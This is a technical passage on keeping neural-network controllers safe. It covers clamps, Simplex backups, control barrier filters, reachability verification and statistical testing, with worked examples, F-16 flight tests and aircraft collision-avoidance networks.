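Limits inside a network protect the plant only while the analysis behind them remains valid. Engineers can add protection outside the network with a run-time assurance component, like the one that corrects the wingman's commands in Have Leash. Its checks don't depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the component again. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that such a component should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace that confidence.

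Suppose the small plant's actuator now accepts commands between −3 and 3, and its equipment tolerates any x between −2 and 2.

### Clamps, rate limits and partial authority

A clamp moves any command outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. If the upper limit is 3, a command of 8 becomes 3. The clamp needs no model of the plant or measurement of its state, but it leaves any command inside the range unchanged, even an unsuitable one. For example, a network stuck at +3 never triggers the clamp, but it takes x from 0 past 2 in six steps.

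A rate limit, like the floating limiter on NASA's F-15, restricts how much the command can change from one step to the next. If the command can change by only 0.5 per step, a network whose output jumps from 0 to +3 and stays there takes eight steps to push x past 2 instead of six. But the limit also slows good corrections. Suppose x is 1.4, the last command was +3 and the network now correctly commands −3. The actuator receives +2.5 and then +2, and x passes 2 on the second step. Without the rate limit, x would have fallen to 1.24 on the first step.

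Engineers can also let the network control only part of the command. If the −3x law always runs and the network can add at most 1 in either direction, the network can shift x by at most 0.5 in the long run. Even if it adds 2.5x, which makes zero unstable, x stops growing at 0.5. But the limit also prevents the network from making large corrections when they would help. Against a steady push of 0.15 per step, the −3x law alone leaves x at 0.75. The network can reduce this to 0.25, but it would have to add −1.5 to bring x to zero.

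### Why a clamp can't keep every limit

With the strongest downward command, −3, the small plant follows

next x = 1.1x − 0.3

If the controller commands −3 when x is 3, x stays at 3. Below 3, the same command makes x fall, but above 3, x grows whatever the controller does. The controller can therefore keep x within a limit of 2, because it can bring x from 2 down to 1.9 in one step. It cannot keep x within a limit of 4 from every starting value within that limit. From 3.5, x passes 4 in eight steps even if the controller commands −3 throughout.

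The range from −3 to 3 is the largest invariant set inside a limit of 4, so any component that enforces that limit must act before x passes 3. With a limit of 2, the whole permitted range is invariant.

When the state has several variables, whether it is in the invariant set depends on their combined values. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it can stop in time only if the square of its speed is at most twice its distance from the wall. At 8 metres from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second.

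### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture combines the network with a simpler backup controller and a monitor that decides which of them controls the plant. At each step, the monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that the network's command would lead to. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. So the plant always stays in states from which the backup can keep it safe, provided it starts in one and the model is accurate.

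The backup can do the network's job poorly as long as it keeps the system safe. For example, a car can brake to a stop, and an aircraft can circle. In one version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor stores the last safe plan and follows it if the backup fails to produce a new one, so engineers don't have to prove that the backup always finds a safe plan.

In one example on the small plant, the backup is the −3x law with its commands clamped between −3 and 3, and the network commands +1 at every step. Once x is close to 2, the backup controls the plant for two or three steps, then the network for one, and the pattern repeats. The command keeps jumping between −3 and 1, so the switching itself causes chatter.

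Engineers can reduce the switching by latching the backup, which keeps it in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. If the backup keeps control until x falls below 1, a full cycle takes about eleven steps instead of three or four, but each interruption of the network's task lasts longer.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. To find it, the filter uses the margin that remains before the limit. On the small plant, the margin to the upper limit is h = 2 − x. Requiring only that h stays positive would let x jump to the edge of its range in one step. A barrier condition also restricts how fast the margin can shrink. If the margin can lose at most half its value per step, then

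2 − next x ≥ 0.5(2 − x)

Substituting the plant's equation gives 2 − 1.1x − 0.1u ≥ 1 − 0.5x, and therefore

u ≤ 10 − 6x

The lower limit gives u ≥ −10 − 6x in the same way. A margin that starts positive can halve at every step without becoming negative, so x never passes 2. A suitable command must also always exist. The hardest case is x = 2, where u must be at most −2, which the actuator can deliver. A function such as h that meets both requirements is called a control barrier function.

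At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − the network's command)²

subject to −10 − 6x ≤ u ≤ 10 − 6x and −3 ≤ u ≤ 3

At x = 1.8, u can be at most −0.8, so the filter changes a proposed +1 to −0.8. The next x is then 1.90, compared with 2.08 without the filter. If the network keeps commanding +1, x approaches 2 and the filtered command approaches −2, without the jumps that the Simplex switch produces.

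The permitted loss of margin determines how early the filter acts:

| Largest loss of margin per step | Upper limit on u | A command of +1 changes once x passes | Filtered command at x = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 − 2x | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 10 − 6x | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 20 − 11x | 1.73 | 0.2 |

A strict condition makes the correction gentler but restricts the network over much more of the safe range.

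The same method works with several commands and limits. If the commands affect the plant's motion linearly, each barrier condition is linear in the commands, and the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. However, the designer must choose a margin that the command affects directly. The car's distance from the wall alone is unsuitable, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Twice the distance minus the square of the speed works, because braking changes it immediately.

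Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the optimisation by blending the main controller's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) × main command + λ × backup command

Their λ is e^(−βh), where β sets how close to the edge of the safe set the backup takes effect. λ is almost 0 far inside the set and 1 at the edge. On the small plant with β = 5, a network that always commands +1 brings x to rest at about 1.94, where the backup's command of −3 has a weight of about 73%. A blend changes the command more than necessary, but it is easier to compute for complicated plants.

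### Calculating the invariant set

Every method so far requires an invariant set, and finding one is usually the hardest part of the design. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds one by working backwards from the limit. For the small plant with a limit of 4, the calculation starts with all states from −4 to 4 and removes those from which no command keeps the next x in that range. The remaining states extend to 3.91 on either side. Repeating the calculation reduces this to 3.83, then 3.75, and eventually 3. Stopping early is dangerous because after ten rounds the set still extends to 3.39, and from that edge the plant can stay within the limit of 4 for only ten steps.

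For plants that move continuously, the method solves a differential equation for the smallest margin the plant will ever have under the best possible commands. Computers usually solve it on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. The simplified aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight variables, so its grid would need ten thousand trillion points.

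A predictive filter moves most of this work to run time. Engineers supply a small set that they know to be safe, and at each step the filter looks for a sequence of commands that leads back to it without breaking a limit. If it finds a sequence that starts with the network's command, it applies that command. Otherwise it applies the closest command for which a sequence exists. On the small plant, let the limit be 4 and the known safe set run from −1 to 1. The range of states that the filter accepts then depends on how far ahead it plans:

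| Steps of planning | Largest x from which the filter finds a way back |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.23 |
| 20 | 2.70 |
| 40 | 2.96 |

Stopping early is safe here, because a short plan only makes the filter more cautious. The computation grows with the length of the plan and the number of state variables and commands, but it doesn't need a grid. Long plans also depend more on accurate measurements. While the small plant's actuator is at its limit, an error of 0.01 in x grows to 0.026 in ten steps and 0.45 in forty.

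Simulating one fixed backup manoeuvre takes less computation than searching for a plan. The simulated path must stay within the limits and end in the known safe set. Fewer states pass this test than a search would accept, because a search might find a different manoeuvre that keeps the plant safe. If the designer combines the simulation with a barrier condition, the filter must also calculate how each state variable along the path depends on each variable at the start, which takes 64 numbers per point in time for eight variables and 169 for thirteen. The blended filter of Singletary and colleagues does not need this calculation.

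Engineers can also train a network to approximate the barrier function. The network runs quickly once trained and needs no grid, but it may be wrong between its training samples, so it needs the same kind of verification as a learned Lyapunov function. *ORN-CBF* (2025) tested learned barriers on a ground robot, where the filter ran 200 times a second on the robot's own computer. The predictive controllers in the comparison ran 20 times a second, predicted ten steps ahead and performed significantly worse. A small quadcopter with four laser distance sensors also flew with a learned barrier, although a computer on the ground did the calculations.

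### When the assurance itself fails

A filter can enforce the wrong limit if its model of the plant is wrong. At x = 2, the small plant's filter commands −2, which should hold x at 2. If the actuator has lost half its effect, x becomes 2.1 and exceeds the limit. A stronger command wouldn't have kept x within the limit, because the weakened actuator can't bring x back from above 1.5.

Comparing the filter's predictions with the measurements would reveal the fault, but perhaps too late. At x = 1.8, the filter predicts a next x of 1.90 and the plant goes to 1.94, when x is already beyond 1.5. It is safer to design for the weakest plausible actuator from the start. A filter that must work with anything from half to full effect has to keep x within 1.5, and it starts to reduce a command of +1 at about 1.08 instead of 1.5. Disturbances also shrink the usable range. A filter that must withstand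 pushes of up to 0.2 per step has to keep x within 1, even though the equipment tolerates 2.

Errors in the measured state have a similar effect. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low when x is 2, the filter allows a command of −1.4 instead of −2, and x rises to 2.06. Engineers can design the filter to use the worst x consistent with the reading. This doesn't help with a sensor stuck at zero, which makes every command within the clamp look safe. The assurance therefore needs an independent sensor, or a check that detects the fault and hands control to something that doesn't rely on the faulty one.

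Sometimes no command satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose a designer gives the filter a limit of 4 without calculating the invariant set. If x starts at 3, the filter allows a command of +1, and x rises to 3.4, 3.7 and then 3.85. Three steps after that harmful command, the condition requires a command of −3.1, which the actuator can't deliver, and x passes 4 two steps later. Setting the limit to 3 or lower prevents this. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller for cases where the optimisation finds no solution.

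A controller may be able to satisfy each constraint separately but not all of them together. In the earlier rate-limit example, where x is 1.4 and the last command was +3, the filter requires u to be at most 1.6, but the rate limit allows nothing below 2.5. Engineers can avoid this conflict by treating the last command as part of the state and calculating an invariant set for x and the last command together.

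An aircraft close to the ground and to the edge of its permitted airspace can face the same problem if separate monitors handle the two hazards. One design deals with the most urgent hazard first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. Another uses a single monitor that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that a single monitor can find better solutions but costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify one by one but depend more on the logic that chooses between them.

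A filter can also keep the plant safe but stuck, a failure called deadlock. Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a goal behind a round obstacle. At the edge of the obstacle, the filter removes the forward part of the command. The command has no sideways part, so the robot stops and stays there. The barrier condition still holds, so a monitor that checks only for violations will not detect the deadlock. Engineers can check for a filter that stays active while the plant makes no progress, then have a route planner choose a way round.

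### Networks that come to depend on the filter

A network trained with a filter may never learn to be safe without it. If the reward on the small plant depends only on keeping x between −2 and 2, a network that always commands +3 receives the maximum reward, because the filter prevents every violation.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 networks in simulation to test for this effect. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of its target at less than 0.2 metres per second, and the run-time assurance enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft got closer. After training, the researchers tested each network with the assurance on and off. These success rates are for one learning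 algorithm and a switch to a backup that the monitor simulates ahead:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with assurance on | Success with assurance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

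Penalising interventions made networks less likely to become dependent on run-time assurance, but some still did. In two dimensions, the penalty also lowered success with the assurance on. Whether a particular network became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training. The networks that performed most reliably without assurance were trained without it and penalised for violations. Such training is an option only where violations do no harm, such as in a simulator.

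If a filter will be on in service, leaving it out of training can reduce performance. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a network together with a learned filter, reports that performance fell when training ignored the filter's effect on the plant, because the network did not adapt to that effect. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed a run-time shield and its penalty from controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command. A measure of deviation from the target rose from 2.95 to 5.81 on a cart-pole and from 2.33 to 6.99 on a quadrotor.

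These findings are compatible. Training with the filter adapts the network to the combined system, but engineers then have to treat a failure of the filter as a failure of the whole controller. Testing with the filter off shows how serious that failure would be. Counting interventions shows how much the system relies on its backup. In one variant in *Learning When to Act*, the network no longer chose the waiting time and the backup took over on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, so a good result from such a system is mostly evidence about the backup.

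### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested their blended filter, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, one of the two aircraft considered for Hobbs and colleagues' Have Leash test. They describe the tests as the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Five flights in September 2024 covered fourteen test points. A human pilot flew in place of a neural network and deliberately tried to break the limits.

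The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In the altitude test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. In other tests, the pilot flew at the boundary of the permitted airspace and rolled towards it. Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft completed all fourteen test points without crossing an altitude limit or an airspace boundary. They don't report the total number of interventions, but the filter had to take back control several times in one ten-minute test.

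The load limit was less exact. The team clamped the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g instead of calculating an invariant set for the measured load. Their model treated the actuator as a simple lag that could not overshoot, but the real response was more complicated, and the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in several tests. The team suggests adding a margin to the clamp, or using a better actuator model with a limit on the state. The paper's "100% success rate" means that the test points were completed, not that every measured quantity stayed inside its limits.

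The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control moved quickly between the pilot's command and the backup as λ rose and fell. A stronger blend or backup would reduce the oscillation, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control near the limit. The filter also began to act well above the altitude floor, which reduced the space where the pilot had full control.

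The tests are good evidence that a filter with a simplified model can work on a real aircraft, even against someone trying to defeat it. They are weaker evidence about neural controllers, because they did not include one and a network may command rapid changes that a pilot would not.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Military aircraft use run-time assurance in regular service. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

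Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with the pilot as the main controller. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map and starts the recovery at the last instant. The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Engineers can verify one familiar manoeuvre in advance, and pilots can recognise it.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes three-quarters of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. AFRL helped develop the system, and its figures don't include the number of unnecessary recoveries, but the system made each of these saves outside a planned test.

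The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the system leaves some collisions unprevented to avoid causing others. It does not act when a supporting system has failed, because a broken navigation sensor, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow.

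Unnecessary recoveries also threatened the system's usefulness. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study to choose the timing, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a threshold 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground. A recovery that starts later than this does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers, which interrupts them less often but gives them less protection.

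## Testing and proving the closed loop

A safety filter relies on a plant model and calculated limits, either of which may be wrong, so engineers check the filter and the network together before the loop goes into service. They start with the quickest methods, simulating the loop from random starting conditions and then searching for conditions that make it fail. After fixing the failures they find, they estimate how often the remaining ones would occur, prove what they can about the model of the loop, and test the hardware last. They simulate before attempting a proof because a proof can take days of computing, while a minute of random simulation may be enough to reveal a failure.

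Retraining the network, even briefly, produces a different controller, and engineers then have to repeat the sequence.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. An upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

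The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a hundred runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3%. For Li and colleagues' twelve-variable quadrotor, a million simulated runs lower the limit to about 3 in a million. A single failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) cites the aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. To support that by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. With a thousand computers each simulating flight a hundred times faster than real time, the tests would take 3.4 years, and engineers would have to repeat them after every change to the network.

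The formula also assumes that each condition occurs as often in testing as it will in service. If the controller is tested only in still air, its failure rate in gusts remains unknown, however many runs it completes without failure.

### Searching for failures

Random runs can easily miss a small fault. For example, a network might command −3x on the small plant everywhere except between x = 0.900 and x = 0.901, where it commands +3. That command moves x to about 1.29, outside the safe range. The strip covers 0.05% of the range from −1 to 1, and runs that start elsewhere in that range never enter it, so only runs that start in the strip fail. A thousand random starts have a 61% chance of missing the strip, and an engineer needs about 6,000 for a 95% chance of hitting it.

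In falsification, an algorithm searches for a failing run. It scores each run by how close the plant came to its limit, then tries new conditions near the runs with the worst scores. This works well when the danger builds up gradually. Under the −3 law, a steady push of 0.15 per step takes x to 0.75, so the algorithm tries stronger pushes and finds that anything above 0.2 takes x past the limit. The scores don't guide the algorithm to the narrow strip, because runs that start just outside it score no worse than their neighbours. Clavière and colleagues point out that falsification can prove that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe.

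A search also reduces the number of runs needed to estimate how often failures occur. If engineers know that failures start only between x = 0.9 and x = 1, they can start every run there. About 1% of those runs will fail, and the region makes up 5% of the full range, so the overall failure rate is about 0.05%. The estimate will be too low if the search missed another failing region.

### A taxiing aircraft

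NASA researchers used a guided search on a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A proportional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. All the tests took place in a commercial flight simulator, which had also supplied the network's training images.

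The search tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the runs completed so far and uses it to choose the next one. It favours conditions near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where another run is most informative. He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, describe what happened when they applied it to several faults and lighting conditions:

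- With the wrong camera brightness or contrast, the aircraft often left the runway, usually to the left. The boundary of the safe settings was curved, so one fixed limit for each setting would describe it badly.
- A black square ten pixels wide, standing in for dirt or an insect on the lens, made little difference in most of the image. Near the horizon or the front wheel, it greatly increased the aircraft's distance from the centre line.
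- The training images showed the runway at 9 a.m. The success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m., then dropped sharply, because part of the wing now cast a shadow on the runway.

The shadow is the most instructive of these because it involves no fault. An engineer who tested only in the morning would have approved a system that fails every sunny afternoon. Another failure had nothing to do with the network. The aircraft never moved because it had run out of fuel, so someone still has to find the cause of each failing run.

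He and colleagues don't compare their search with random sampling, so their study doesn't show how many runs the search saved. Saving runs matters because each one is slow. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* reports that a run takes about three minutes. At that rate, 3,000 runs without a failure would take 150 hours and would support the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

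He and Schumann also compared two networks for steering the aircraft. One had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. Testing the networks alone would have overstated how much they differed in the closed loop.

### Calculating every state the loop can reach

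Each simulated run covers a single starting state. Reachability analysis covers a whole set of them at once, in four steps:

1. Choose a set of starting states.
2. Find limits on the commands the network can give anywhere in that set.
3. Put the states and commands into the plant's equation to find limits on the next states.
4. Check that the new set avoids the hazard, then repeat from step 2.

The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software computes larger ones that contain them. If the larger sets avoid the hazard, the exact sets do too. If the larger sets touch it, the loop may be unsafe, or the calculation may just be too loose.

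The bounds loosen quickly. If x starts between 0.9 and 1 on the small plant and the controller is u = −3x, the next x is 1.1x + 0.1u = 0.8x, which lies between 0.72 and 0.80. When x and u are bounded separately, 1.1x lies between 0.99 and 1.10 and 0.1u lies between −0.30 and −0.27, so the computed range for the next x widens to between 0.69 and 0.83.

The upper end, 0.83, combines x = 1 with the command −2.7, which the network gives only at x = 0.9. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that this kind of calculation assumes the network could give the worst command in its range at every state. At each step, the true range shrinks by a fifth, but the calculated range becomes 1.4 times as wide because the widths of the two terms add (1.1 + 0.3). By the ninth step, the calculation can no longer rule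 out that x exceeds the limit of 1, although the true x is close to 0.13.

| Step | True range of x | x and u bounded separately | The same, with the starting set split into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.24 to 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.12 to 0.13 | −0.91 to 1.16 | 0.02 to 0.24 |

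Splitting the set helps because x varies less within each piece, which rules out more of the impossible combinations. But every piece still widens by a factor of 1.4 per step, so ten pieces only postpone the false alarm from step 9 to step 16. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of cells in the grids used to calculate invariant sets.

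A better repair is to keep track of how the command depends on the state. For a ReLU unit whose input v lies between −1 and 1, the output is never below 0 and never above (v + 1)/2. A verifier combines such straight-line bounds layer by layer to get an upper and a lower line for the command as a function of x. If both lines stay within 0.05 of −3x, so does the command, and the next x is within 0.005 of 0.8x. After the first step, x is between 0.715 and 0.805, and over many steps the width of this range settles at 0.05 instead of growing.

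Engineers can combine the two repairs. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) used straight-line limits together with splitting. The resulting sets had a tenth of the excess size of those from an earlier method and took half as long to compute. Jafarpour and colleagues applied their own way of tracking the dependence to a simulated line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

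These calculations normally cover a fixed number of steps, but they extend to unlimited time if a new set fits inside the one it came from. Starting from every x between −1 and 1, the calculation that tracks how u depends on x gives −0.805 to 0.805 after one step, so the loop never leaves the safe range. Bounding x and u separately gives −1.4 to 1.4, which is too wide to prove this. The same check detects the network with the faulty strip, because the limits on its command near x = 0.9 have to include +3.

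Theorem provers are another way to reason about a closed loop over unlimited time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to a neural car controller.

### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Aircraft collision avoidance has become a standard problem for these methods. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, called the intruder. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, gets its advice from tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older flight computers. An alternative design replaces the tables with 45 small networks that need about 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

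The first proofs covered only the networks. Using a verifier called Reluplex, researchers showed, for example, that the system always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. But an alert doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other.

Clavière and colleagues extended the analysis to the closed loop, including the time between commands. To keep the analysis manageable, they assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speeds, and that the intruder never turns. Proofs of this kind have shown that the aircraft can't collide in certain sets of encounters. If the analysis lets both aircraft accelerate more freely, the proof will probably fail because some unlikely combination of movements causes a collision.

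*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It uses nine networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. In its model, the other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. The pilot responds to each advisory a second late and, while an alert is active, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

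They divided the possible states into cells and used a verifier to list every advisory the network could give in each cell. They split cells with several possible advisories further, down to a minimum size. They then calculated the probability of reaching a near-collision from each cell, working backwards from the near-collision cells, which have probability 1. Every other cell's probability is the average of the probabilities of its possible next cells, weighted by how likely each one is.

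Wherever there is doubt, the method assumes the worst. If two equally likely outcomes lead to cells with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.2. But if the second outcome might also land in a neighbouring cell whose probability is 0.5, the method uses 0.5 for that outcome, and the average rises to 0.3. It also assumes the most dangerous advisory on the cell's list.

The effects of these assumptions accumulate. In a simplified trial in which the intruder always started out descending at 90 feet per second, the first division into cells gave a limit of 1.0, which guarantees nothing. Splitting the cells where the next probabilities differed most lowered the limit to 0.0305, with 8.9 million cells. Further splitting lowered it only to 0.0268 and took four times as long.

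For the full model, the upper limit on the probability was 0.0605 for any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft were descending fast and the intruder was about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the limit was 0.0473. In the comparisons Katz and colleagues plotted, random simulations gave slightly lower probabilities, so the limit was fairly tight in those cases.

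The 6% chance of a near-collision can't be compared directly with aviation's target of one in a billion, because the 6% applies to the worst possible encounter with an unreliable pilot, while the target applies to an average hour of flight. To compare them, an engineer would need to know how often such encounters happen. The analysis also revealed an error in the limits used to generate the networks' advice, which Katz and colleagues say would have been easy to overlook.

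### Counterexamples that need a second look

An annual competition for verification tools uses similar collision-avoidance networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for an aircraft descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. The tools tested four initial rates of descent and two assumptions about how hard the pilot responds.

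| Initial descent (feet per second) | Medium response | Least helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Counterexample |
| 25.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 28.5 | Counterexample | Counterexample |

Two tools obtained all eight results, each in less than half a second, and a third agreed on the four it tried. No network could have met the requirement, because at 28.5 feet per second even the strongest climb the benchmark allows, started immediately, leaves the aircraft only 93 to 97 feet apart after two seconds. The results therefore don't show that the networks give dangerous advice.

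The aircraft would not be about to collide either, because they start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation and the test ends after 10. The requirement covers only vertical distance, so a crossing counts as a failure even when the aircraft are far apart horizontally. A counterexample proves that the loop can violate the stated requirement, but engineers still have to find out whether the network, the starting states or the requirement is at fault.

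### How large a loop can the tools handle?

The 2026 competition had four tools and twelve benchmarks, and all the tools ran on the same hardware. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it safe, in 135 and 412 s; a third failed |
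| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes; a third failed |
| Simple aircraft model | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a counterexample, in 2 to 7 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it for a smaller starting set, in 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

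The number of state variables isn't the only difficulty. The quadrotor has twelve and the docking spacecraft four, but the spacecraft's speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, which the tools handle badly. The cart's controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and the calculated set can grow with each one.

Training can greatly affect how long a network takes to verify. The two robot networks have the same size and task, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. An engineer who intends to prove something about a network should therefore plan for the proof before training, as with the Lyapunov methods described earlier.

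The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Djebko and colleagues' satellite controller is small, but it takes 39 inputs. Progress has also been slow. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the lists of solved and unsolved cases were essentially unchanged. The main change was in speed. After its developers rewrote some of its software, one tool needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum.

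### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the loop, and the deployed system can differ from it in at least four ways.

The real plant or its timing may differ from what a proof assumes. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled each command as constant for 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that the pendulum reaches its safe range in time. The fourth tool can only handle a network that updates its command continuously, and with that timing the same network fails because the pendulum arrives too late from one corner of the starting set. Both results are correct, but at most one can apply to a given machine, depending on how its controller updates the command.

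Engineers can include some of this uncertainty in the calculation. If the small plant's growth factor can be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2, the −3 law moves any x between 0.9 and 1 to a value between 0.63 and 0.90. This range is much wider than before but still safe.

Sensors are harder to model. Everett and colleagues' method allows for measurement errors of a known maximum size. On the small plant, an error of up to 0.1 widens the range at the first step from 0.72–0.80 to 0.69–0.83. But the maximum error that a wing's shadow can cause in a vision network is hard to determine. The proofs in the competition all assume that the controller receives the true state, and Katz and colleagues say that their method won't scale to networks that take images as input.

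The arithmetic may also change, because verifiers often analyse a network at high precision, while the controller's computer may store its weights or commands more coarsely. If the small plant's computer rounds −3x to the nearest whole number, the command is zero whenever x is within about 0.17 of zero. A small deviation then grows until the computer sends −1 or 1, which shrinks it, and then it grows again. The proof that x stays between −1 and 1 still holds, but a proof that x settles at zero does not. Rounding the weights can be worse. A slope of −1.04 stored to one decimal place becomes −1.0, and deviations stop shrinking altogether.

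Under European aviation guidance, which He and Schumann summarise, developers should document such simplifications and assess their effect on the network's behaviour. The guidance doesn't establish how often the simplifications cause problems. The safest course is to verify the rounded network itself, or to add the largest rounding error to the limits on its command.

Finally, the proved property may not match the hazard. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds, during which the car in front loses less than a third of its speed. It does not rule out a later collision. The collision-avoidance benchmark has the opposite problem and reports a failure where there is no collision. Engineers can catch both problems by comparing each proved property with the hazard analysis, including how long the hazard can last.

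### Testing the hardware against the model

Hardware tests are too slow and expensive to show that failures are rare. Even if the fourteen F-16 test points of Singletary and colleagues had been independent repetitions of one test, fourteen passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%.

Tests are much better at exposing a wrong model, because a proof comes with predictions that engineers can check at every step. Suppose the small plant's actuator has lost half its strength. From x = 0.9, with a command within 0.05 of −3x, the model predicts a next x between 0.715 and 0.725, but the plant goes to about 0.855. This single step shows that the proof doesn't apply to this machine. A test that only watched for violations would have passed, because x is still well inside its safe range.

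Engineers should therefore record the state, the commands and their timing on the real machine, and compare each measured step with the calculated set after allowing for sensor error. They should also test the assumptions under the hardest conditions, such as the heaviest load, the longest delay and the worst light. The F-16 flights tested the load limit this way, and the small breaches exposed the flaw in the actuator model.

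## Deciding whether the controller may be used

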